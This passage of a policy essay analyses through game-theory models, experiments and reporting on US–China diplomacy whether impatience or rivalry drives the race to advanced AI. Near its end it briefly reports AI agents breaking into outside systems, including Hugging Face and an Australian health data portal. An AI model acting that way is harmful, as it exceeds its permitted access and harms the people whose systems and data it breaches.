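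In theory, the second player should fight at once if the game is likely to continue, and accept a good enough offer if it isn't. Tingley compared games with a 70 percent and a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round. Once the students had some experience, they refused 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one. The overall difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but it was clearer among generous offers, where the theory predicts the largest gap. Students often refused offers in both games, partly because the offers were lower than the theory predicts. The experiment also varied how likely the game was to continue rather than how much students cared about later money. Still, it gives some support to the worry that a state which expects to fall behind may act sooner if it cares about the future.

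If the first country to build superintelligence could shape the world for centuries, a government that cared about those centuries would place a very high value on being first. It would also place a very high value on avoiding extinction, so patience could either encourage or discourage cooperation with rivals.

The outcome then depends on how much worse the government thinks its rival's victory would be than its own. For example, a government might value a future under its own control at 100, a future under its rival's control at 50 and extinction at 0. Holding back gives it an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 75. Racing raises its chance of winning to 75 percent if humanity survives but adds a 10 percent risk of extinction, for an expected value of about 79, so it races. If it valued the rival's future at 80, holding back would be worth 90 and racing about 86, so it would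 hold back. Caring a thousand times more about the future would multiply all four expected values by a thousand and change neither decision. A patient government that thinks its rival's victory would be tolerable is therefore a much better partner than an equally patient one that thinks it would ruin the future.

### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, patience can help or harm cooperation, because a patient firm cares more about both the later profits that a disaster would destroy and those that a lead would bring.

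The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full speed. A year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about α and lowers its rival's by about β (not a discount factor here). As before, both firms risk a disaster only while the more capable one is above the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the first, firms race whatever happens. In the second, which they call pacing, tied firms advance together along the safety threshold. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger as long as it stays behind, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it catch up.

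Suppose α is 12 percent, β is 10 percent and g is one half. If both firms race, profits grow by 2 percent a year. If both pace, profits grow by 1 percent a year and there is no danger. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up about 6 percentage points of growth a year. With these numbers, when the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold, the possibilities fall into three regions.

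| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | Only racing | The extra growth from joint racing outweighs the danger |
| 1 to 6 percent | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer joint pacing, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
| Above 6 percent | Only pacing | A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does |

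In general, the region's boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Neither depends on the discount rate, so patience doesn't change the region if the hazard is constant.

Patience matters when the danger grows during the race. Racing firms move further above the threshold over time, so the most dangerous period comes late, and patient firms give it more weight. Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year of racing, the equivalent constant hazard is about 7.5 percent at a discount rate of 3.5 percent and 4.7 percent at 15 percent. Only pacing is therefore stable for the patient firms, while the impatient firms could end up racing or pacing. The switch between these two cases happens at a discount rate between 8 and 9 percent.

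In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If both expect pacing, they can sustain it by threatening to race forever if either starts racing. But they will race if that is what they expect of each other, even though both would prefer to pace.

Patient firms can also cooperate in a more dangerous way. In part of the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms profit more than they would from pacing if one takes a turn at risky development and the other gets its turn later. With a constant hazard of 4 percent and the numbers above, this requires a discount rate below 8 percent. The arrangement carries a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid, and that risk also falls on people outside the firms, who get none of the profits.

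Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, especially for impatient firms. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, and the hazard is a constant 4 percent, pacing remains stable with deployment delays of up to about 26 years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, but only 6 years at 15 percent.

Those limits are long because a lead is worth little in this example. They become much shorter if a year of racing nearly triples a firm's profit and cuts its rival's by almost two-thirds. The patient firms can then tolerate a delay of about twenty months, and the impatient firms only about five. So patience helps firms tolerate secrecy even if the hazard is constant, but stronger rivalry can remove most of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. If the hazard is above the upper boundary,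 pacing is stable regardless of the delay.

### How much racing impatience can explain

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a numerical model to study a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

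Gan takes the speed and danger of the race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that research to 0.06 percent of computing power. The same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent.

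At the racing speed, one more month of delay by all three companies would reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole race) by 0.083, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, so companies acting together would accept a month of delay for a reduction of just 0.0025. A company acting alone would need 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. That is still less than a tenth of the reduction available, so impatience and the hazard each company ignores only partly explain why companies race so fast, and the contest for the prize must explain the rest.

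This result is partly built into the calculation, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on research, as in the worked example. The calculation therefore shows that a modest discount rate can't explain a race that is both this fast and this dangerous. It doesn't measure how strongly real companies care about being first.

The same formulas show how impatient decision-makers would have to be to choose the racing speed if there were no prize for winning. The table extends the calculation to two rivals that each count half of the hazard.

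| Chance of catastrophe at racing speed | Reduction in cumulative hazard per month of delay | Yearly discount rate needed for one decision-maker | Yearly discount rate needed for two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.083 | About 99% | About 50% |
| 25% | 0.017 | About 21% | About 10% |
| 10% | 0.0063 | About 8% | About 4% |
| 5% | 0.0031 | About 4% | About 2% |

No plausible discount rate explains the race if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 75 percent. At 10 percent, the higher American rate of 7 percent would be more than enough to explain a race between two rivals, even if neither cared about winning. Two governments could therefore race at the same speed, one because it fears losing and the other because it thinks the danger is small and far enough away.

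Gan also finds that the contest explains less of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the danger is lower. Removing only the contest from the model closes 91 percent of the gap when the risk from racing is 75 percent, and 69 percent when that risk is 25 percent. If Gan first makes companies count all of the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap in the first case and 20 percent in the second. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the harm is freer to pursue the prize.

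Some of this carries over to states. A government also gains from being first and ignores much of the harm its choices cause foreigners. But the companies in Gan's model, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, lose only money in a catastrophe, so both models probably understate what a government thinks it has to lose. On the other hand, a government may want to win for the sake of its own security, which could matter more than any commercial prize.

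Nobody can impose a common rule on two governments the way a government could on its own companies. If one company in Gan's model slows to the common-rule pace on its own, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Slowing alone brings about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, though more than it does in the RAND model, where one racer is as dangerous as two. Gan models verified restraint between countries separately.

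### When waiting has no value

A state that can choose when to deploy a risky technology has what economists call a real option. If deployment is irreversible and the outcome uncertain, waiting is valuable because the state may learn something that prevents a mistake. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the United States and China are accelerating, even though this theory seems to recommend delay, because the fear of pre-emption can destroy the value of waiting.

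In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. The first state to deploy it pays an investment cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss. As an illustration, suppose the prize is 100, the investment is 10, the loss is 1,000, and each year of safety research reduces the remaining danger by about 39 percent.

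A state with no rival would wait about five years, until the chance of a safe outcome reached 92 percent, before the expected benefit of deployment outweighed the expected harm. A state that expects its rival to deploy immediately would act after about two and a half months, when the chance was only 10 percent. At that point, deploying and letting the rival deploy both have an expected value of −900. Although both states expect a disaster, any further progress on safety makes going first the better choice.

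A more patient government would race just as early, because the shared loss cancels out of the decision to pre-empt. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work unless something changes the payoffs.

Whether this describes the real race depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the rival would immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival also waited, both could use the time to make their systems safer. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could make waiting worthwhile again while the rival was still far from AGI, but warns that a laggard might rush out an unsafe system if monitoring showed that the leader was close.

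The second assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept 40 percent of a safe prize, neither state would try to pre-empt the other until the chance of safety reached 50 percent, after about seventeen months. If the loser kept half, the incentive to pre-empt would disappear. A government that shares Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage therefore has much less reason to behave as Tan predicts.

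Patience could even make pre-emption more attractive if each state thinks its own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. For example, a government might expect a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it deploys first and a 20 percent chance if its rival does, and expect a catastrophe to cause a loss of 10,000 thirty years after deployment. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, it would value the reduction in risk from going first at about 356, compared with about 15 at a rate of 15 percent. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and warns that it can drive the states that worry most about catastrophe to race hardest.

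### How to tell impatience from rivalry

A government that races because it is impatient looks much like one that races because it fears its rival or doubts the danger exists. Tingley quotes Fearon's warning that many things could influence how leaders value present and future benefits, which makes their discount rates hard to measure. Leaders' choices would be better evidence than answers about how patient they are, particularly in situations where impatience, fear and doubt would lead them to act differently.

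Safety spending is the simplest case. Research that a government can share with its rival costs money but need not slow its own companies, so fear of losing the race is a poor reason to refuse it. If Shulman and Thornley are right that a large programme would pass ordinary American cost-benefit tests, a government that refused to fund one would probably be impatient or unconvinced of the danger. It might instead hope that its rival would pay, but that is a weaker explanation if the programme's benefits to its own citizens exceed the full cost.

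Researchers could separate impatience from doubt by comparing how a government treats dangers that it considers equally likely and equally severe but expects at different times. An impatient government would accept burdensome limits to guard against an AI-assisted attack next year but reject equally burdensome ones to guard against a loss of control in fifteen years, while a government that doubted both dangers would reject both. Responses to new forecasts are a less useful test, because if AGI is expected sooner, both the prize and the danger usually are too.

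A government's response to a secure lead would test whether it was racing because of rivalry. If inspectors could show the government that its rival was several years behind, fear of losing would no longer be a good reason to hurry, so it should slow down if that fear was its main motive. If it kept going at full speed, it would more likely be impatient for the gains or unconcerned about the risk. The test would fail if the government didn't trust the inspectors, or if it wanted a lead large enough to dominate its rival.

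Negotiations are harder to interpret. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so a lack of serious talks may reflect poor monitoring rather than impatience. A long dispute over terms could even indicate patience. Changing one part of a proposed agreement at a time would reveal more. If better inspection persuaded a reluctant government to sign, mistrust was probably the main obstacle. If the government refused even a well-verified agreement but accepted a version that delivered some of the benefits before its leader left office, the main obstacle was probably impatience.

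## How the stakes of the United States and China differ

Premise 5 of the argument from timing is that the stake in cooperation shrinks by different amounts for different powers. Governments can differ both in how patient they are and in when they expect a catastrophe, and the expected timing can matter more than patience. A common version of the premise focuses on patience, contrasting a far-sighted China with a United States that looks no further than the next election.

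Suppose two governments would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and cooperation would cut the risk by ten percentage points. The first discounts at 7 percent a year and expects the catastrophe in five years, so its effective stake is 71. The second discounts at 3.5 percent but expects it in twenty years, so its effective stake is 50. The more patient government has less reason to cooperate, and it would need a discount rate of about 1.7 percent to have the same stake as the first.

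### Time in office

Donald Trump must leave office in January 2029, while Xi Jinping has no set date to step down. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi's more powerful post, leader of the Communist Party, has no formal term limit. But Xi is 73, and illness, death or a rebellion within the party could end his rule.

Suppose Xi has a 5 percent chance of leaving office each year, and each leader cares only about what happens while he is in office. Xi would count a loss two years from now at about 90 percent of its full size and a loss ten years from now at about 60 percent. Trump would count the two-year loss in full and ignore the ten-year loss. Xi would therefore give more weight than Trump only to dangers that arrive after Trump leaves office. The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would put the most important decisions within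 Trump's term.

The end of an American presidency also affects China's stake, because a new president may drop what the old one agreed. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue talking to China about AI, and that they didn't seem particularly interested. If Beijing thinks the next president has an even chance of abandoning an agreement, then after January 2029 it should expect only half the safety the agreement promises. China could therefore see little at stake in a deal even if it were perfectly patient.

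### What the two governments plan for

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, treats AI as a contest for global dominance. Much of it covers near-term steps for federal agencies, such as removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and promoting exports of American AI. Under the plan, agencies should also test the most advanced models for national security risks and support research on controlling AI.

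China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its AI Plus policy a month later to spread AI through industry, science, consumption and public services. The council wants adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it wants China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee included AI Plus in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.

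The Chinese dates are later, but they are for gains. A target for 2035 shows that officials think about 2035, but not how much weight they would give to a catastrophe in that year. The State Council set its first adoption target only about two years ahead, so both governments expect gains soon, as assumed in premise 1. Neither the Action Plan nor AI Plus includes a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how large either government thinks its stake is.

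The two governments seem to hope for different gains from AI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on achieving AGI, while China is focused on spreading AI through manufacturing, humanoid robots and the rest of its economy. Gains from wide adoption depend less on being ahead than gains from AGI do. A limit on training the most advanced models might therefore do China little harm, while a limit on using AI in factories could harm China more than it would harm the United States.

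American officials often describe the final prize as enormous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Taken literally, such statements imply that second place is worth almost nothing, which would make restraint a large sacrifice. But officials who want support for a race have reason to exaggerate the prize, and neither man said when he expected the race to end.

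### Whether China's government is more patient

People usually cite China's long-term plans and Xi's open-ended rule as evidence that its government is patient. Its investment rate also suggests patience, since China invests roughly 40 percent of its GDP, about twice the American share, and so gives up consumption now for income later. But an impatient government trying to meet an annual growth target might invest just as much, because building a railway raises this year's measured output even if no one ever uses it.

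Beijing sets an annual growth target, which was about 5 percent for 2025. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that Chinese provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew faster. An official who hopes to move up within a few years therefore has reason to prefer quick adoption of AI to precautions against later harm. AI Plus may strengthen that incentive, because superiors can count the factories that use AI but not the accidents a cautious official prevented.

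The same incentive may be weaker at the top of the party. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence that the party rewarded growth with promotion to its highest ranks, where factional ties mattered more. Short horizons could therefore be more common among the officials who carry out AI policy than among the leaders who would negotiate with Washington. Both studies predate the AI race, and Xi has since emphasized national security more relative to growth.

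Even a patient government may hurry if it thinks its chances are getting worse. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that Chinese power is near its peak and that China's leaders may take greater risks before it declines. China's shortage of computing power could have a similar effect in AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up with their American competitors.

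If Xi believed that the gap would become permanent within a few years, he could care a great deal about 2050 and still want to race now. He could also conclude that China had already lost and should seek limits on the winner. There is good evidence that China's leaders make long plans, but almost none about how they would weigh a sure loss today against a possible catastrophe in fifteen years.

### Whether elections shorten American horizons

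Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness suggests that elections shorten politicians' time horizons. But before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had already begun to cause problems that voters could see. Voters from both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres, which critics blame for noise and pollution, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A politician who cared only about the next election might therefore support some limits on AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

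In response, Trump kept pressing for data centres and told communities to make the companies pay them, but he also announced "joint guardrails" with China. Technology outages had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Immediate harms can create pressure for safety measures, but not necessarily for the ones that would prevent a later catastrophe, since voters who object to noise, for example, may be satisfied with quieter buildings.

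VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. She is one member of a large chamber, but her two-year term has not stopped her from taking a later danger seriously.

American chip policy is also evidence that Washington considers the future. Restricting sales to China costs American companies revenue now to protect a lead later. Biden introduced broad controls in 2022, and although Trump has allowed licensed sales of the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, he tightened the rules again in November 2026. The government is being patient in order to win the race, and that patience does not make it more willing to cooperate.

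Elections affect the continuity of policy more visibly than they affect patience. Trump dropped Biden's AI talks with China and revived them more than a year later. A rival that watches such reversals will doubt any American promise of long-term restraint, even if the president making it is sincere.

### The leader and the follower

In April 2026 Bessent put American AI just three to six months ahead of China's, according to the Miami Herald. He thinks the gap in chips is much wider, and said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. American companies also have far more money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times in May that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public were worth about $20 billion.

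Because one is ahead of the other, the United States and China would prefer different limits on AI even if they feared catastrophe equally. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries stop training new models for a year, the gap is still six months when they resume. If they instead agree not to go beyond the current American level, China can reach that level in six months and the American lead disappears. The United States should therefore prefer the pause, and China the cap. As in Fearon's bargaining model, they could argue for a long time over which to choose, even if both prefer either agreement to none.

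Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". A freeze that preserved the American lead would give them some grounds for this. That lead also helps explain why they want to discuss chips when Americans want to discuss safety, since access to chips determines how fast China could catch up and so how much it would give up by stopping. According to the newspaper, Americans worry in turn that Beijing will exaggerate its weakness to win concessions. Washington came to believe that earlier agreements, including the one admitting China to the World Trade Organization, had put American companies at a disadvantage.

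The follower also has less control over the danger. Suppose American restraint would cut the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points and Chinese restraint by two, and each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Before discounting, American restraint is worth 80 to each country and Chinese restraint only 20. If each country would lose 40 by showing restraint, the United States should slow down whatever China does, while China should slow down only as part of a deal.

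That result depends on the United States having a comfortable lead. If slowing down unilaterally would let China overtake it, the United States could easily lose more than 80. China may be tempted to take risks that a leader would avoid, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model. A lead of three to six months is therefore awkward, because it is large enough that most of the danger comes from American laboratories, but Washington would still fear losing it.

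### The dispute over China's aims

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking such a race. Sullivan also thinks Chinese leaders believe in AGI less strongly than Americans do. China's AI Plus initiative supports this view, because it sets targets for adoption, none of which requires a Chinese company to build AGI first.

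Other evidence suggests that China has at least some interest in the prize. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chinese companies have been more explicit, with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, describing AGI in September 2025 as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. Alibaba's goal is not government policy, but Beijing could adopt it quickly if it came to see the prize as real.

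Remler doubts that China is behind by choice. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Sheehan says some Americans also suspect that China's talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme. Nobody has produced public evidence of such a programme, though the lack of evidence does not rule one out.

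A country that lacks the chips to race behaves much like one that doesn't want to race, so China's choices when it can get better chips are more informative than its officials' statements. Bessent has noted that Chinese companies placed few orders for the H200 because China is trying to build its own chips. A government determined to reach AGI within a year or two would probably buy every good chip it could. Weak demand suggests that Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of speed, but it could also mean that Beijing expects a long race and does not want to depend on an American supplier.

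If China does expect a smaller prize, it gives up less by holding back, but its effective stake doesn't change, because the stake depends only on the loss. The table uses the RAND game, with both countries counting the catastrophic loss at 15 and a cautious country having a one-in-four chance of beating a reckless one. Both countries value being first at 100. The United States values being second at 20, while China values it at 60 because it expects to copy and use what the winner builds. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

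| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 60, 80 | 25, 75 |
| **United States races** | 65, 55 | 45, 65 |

China would hold back if it were sure that the United States would too, because its payoff would then be 80, against 75 for racing. But the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and China's best reply is to race as well, for a payoff of 65 rather than 55. Both countries are equally patient and equally afraid of catastrophe, so the deal fails because the United States expects a larger prize. In this example, Washington might do more for cooperation by questioning its own claims about the prize than by trying to persuade Beijing of the danger.

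In the table, China has lower expectations because it doubts that the winner could dominate the loser, though it believes in AGI. If it doubted AGI itself, it would discount both the benefits of winning and the danger of catastrophe. A government that values first and second place as the United States does in the table, but thinks AGI only half as likely, would halve both its expected gain from racing and its expected loss from catastrophe, and it would still race. It might even be harder to persuade not to race than a government that believes in AGI, because its interim gains would keep their full value.

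The two kinds of doubt call for different diplomacy. Evidence about dangerous behaviour in AI systems could persuade a government that doubts AGI, but it could also convince that government that AGI is worth pursuing. American officials risk the same effect when they tell China that AGI will decide the future.

### The talks from 2024 to December 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to open talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and soon turned to export controls. This account may be one-sided, since the attendees the newspaper names were American officials, but it fits Sullivan's view that China saw little connection between loss of control and how it was using AI.

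In Peru that November, the two presidents made a narrower agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear war was a familiar danger, and neither military had to give up a system it was known to want. Trump took office two months later, and the talks lapsed.

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they believed that the winner would take everything. Bessent attributed the discussions to the American lead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think they would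 be happening if China were ahead, and he expected the United States to spread its own practices and values worldwide.

In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this proposal with Trump's public statements. On the day of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

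The summit produced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

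In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these aims would require either country to slow down, and Bessent told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

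Six days later, the Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

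Most of what the public knows about the military understanding comes from Bessent's television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major operation should begin without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump's guardrails are even vaguer, because he did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them.

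The White House had promised another exchange under the dialogue by November. It is unclear whether officials held one apart from the leaders' meeting.

### Why the two governments agreed to talk

One explanation, following the argument from timing, is that the danger came closer. Trump's officials showed little interest in AI talks with China until a model appeared that could break into banks and hospitals, then changed their position within weeks. Discounting barely reduces the weight of a harm that could happen this year. The summer's break-ins by AI agents into outside systems would have had the same effect, and an incident channel is a direct response to that kind of event.

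The evidence for a similar change in Beijing is weaker. Xi's calls for human control use almost the same words as China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which came seven months before the Geneva talks. They may therefore not be a new position, even though they sound like a reversal of what his delegation said in Geneva. China's willingness to set up a channel is better evidence of a change.

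A second explanation is that both governments agreed only to measures that require no sacrifice. Neither has promised to delay a model, admit inspectors or give up a military system. China gains by looking responsible, particularly to the developing countries it is courting. Roytburg reports that in July it launched an international organisation for AI cooperation with 29 countries. The United States gains a way to promote its own testing methods, and both leaders have a success to announce at each summit. Xi also wants looser chip controls, so he has reason to keep talking however dangerous he thinks AI is.

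Some of these commitments would have drawbacks for the governments if they took them seriously. Laws that require companies to report incidents would be a burden, and the reports could reveal weaknesses to a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. A strict rule on human involvement would therefore take away something they value, but an unwritten rule that nobody monitors does not.

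The two explanations are compatible. Suppose a government gives up 1 unit of benefit to open a channel for talks, which cuts the risk of a 1,000-unit loss by 0.2 percentage points. At a discount rate of 7 percent, that cut is worth 0.5 units today if the danger is twenty years away and 1.7 if it is two years away, so the channel is worthwhile only in the second case. Suppose also that a pause means giving up 60 units and, because the other side might cheat, cuts the risk by only five percentage points. That cut is worth about 13 units in the first case and 44 in the second, so the government refuses to pause in either case. Nearer dangers can therefore explain why talks began when they did, while how much governments would give up through restraint explains why the talks have produced so little.

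Neither explanation accounts for Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China were ahead. If he meant it, Washington is talking partly because it feels secure in its lead, and it might stop talking if China caught up, which is when a race would be most dangerous. His remark also suggests that a nearer danger is not enough by itself to make the leading power agree to talks.

More burdensome steps would be the best evidence that the two governments are responding to the danger itself. Few signs of such steps appeared between May and November, even though Hugging Face had suffered its break-in and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Six months is a short time for diplomacy, however, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic goal for November was a conversation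 about how each country sees the risks. Requiring companies in both countries to report incidents would be an early sign that the governments were going further, because it would burden both of them before either could be sure of a benefit.

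## What experiments and past treaties show about delayed losses

Researchers have asked groups of people to prevent a shared loss, and varied how distant or uncertain the outcome was. These experiments cannot reproduce a race between two governments. Treaties provide a second kind of evidence, because governments have sometimes paid to prevent harm that was decades away.

### The collective-risk game

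*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six students played a ten-round game. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they all faced a known risk of losing everything they had left.

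An equal share of the target was €20. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. When the risk of losing everything was 90 percent, five groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. At 50 percent one group succeeded, and at 10 percent none did.

The failures at the lower risks are easy to explain. At a 50 percent risk, players who all give nothing can expect to keep €20 each, the same as if they all pay their share, and at 10 percent they can expect to keep €36. At 90 percent they can expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still failed. Delay can't have been the reason, because the loss was immediate. Players may have held back because they hoped the others would pay, or feared that they wouldn't.

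Delaying the loss would make players less willing to contribute, just as lowering its risk would. Suppose they could spend their money now but would face a 90 percent chance of losing €40 later. At a 7 percent annual discount rate, paying an equal share would be worthwhile only if the loss came within about nine years.

### Delaying the reward

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) tested delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Each player had €40 and immediately kept whatever they didn't contribute. Each also had a €45 bonus, which was safe if the group raised €120 and otherwise had a 90 percent chance of being lost. The researchers varied what happened to the bonus, and the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports the results.

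| Use of the €45 bonus | Groups that reached €120 | Average raised |
|---|---|---|
| Players received it the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Players received it seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Researchers spent it on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The oak-tree version of the experiment changed who would benefit as well as how long the benefit was delayed, so it doesn't clearly show that a delay of decades destroys cooperation. The Long Now Foundation notes that the reward was trees, while the other two versions offered money. A player who cared only about money would have given nothing for the trees even if they had grown overnight. Yet players gave about €9.50 each, and one group raised €116, according to Jacquet's account in Edge's *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION*.

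The seven-week version is the better test of delay because the same people received the same money. Fewer groups succeeded than in the next-day version, but if delay had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 37 percent of the time.

Ordinary discounting can't explain the gap either. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, a seven-week wait reduces the value of the bonus by less than €1, and paying an equal share would still be worthwhile unless a player valued the later money at less than half its amount. If the effect is real, it probably comes from present bias, doubt that the money will arrive, or an expectation that other players will be impatient. Expecting others to be impatient could also deter a patient government from holding back.

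Another experiment tested separately how delay and the recipient's identity affect generosity. Participants received $7 and decided how much to leave for a later participant, knowing that the researchers would add 50 percent. They left less if that person would take part in six months rather than the same day, or came from a different university. Delay alone therefore reduced generosity, although giving to a stranger differs from cooperating against a shared danger.

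Results from other games are mixed. According to the review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, time can be a barrier to cooperation, but trust holds up surprisingly well over short delays. In one experiment it covers, pairs with slightly different time preferences coordinated better than pairs with identical ones. When the differences were larger, the less patient players took more of the money early and the more patient players took more later. This is some evidence against premise 5, that unequal discounting makes a deal harder.

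### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

A forecast AI catastrophe is both distant and uncertain, but an experiment can vary the delay or the uncertainty alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked groups of ten students to pay for cuts in imaginary emissions. If a group cut too little, a catastrophe cost each player €15. Some groups knew that they had to cut 150 units. Others knew only that the required cut was between 100 and 200 units, with every value equally likely.

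Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, even though the loss was no further away.

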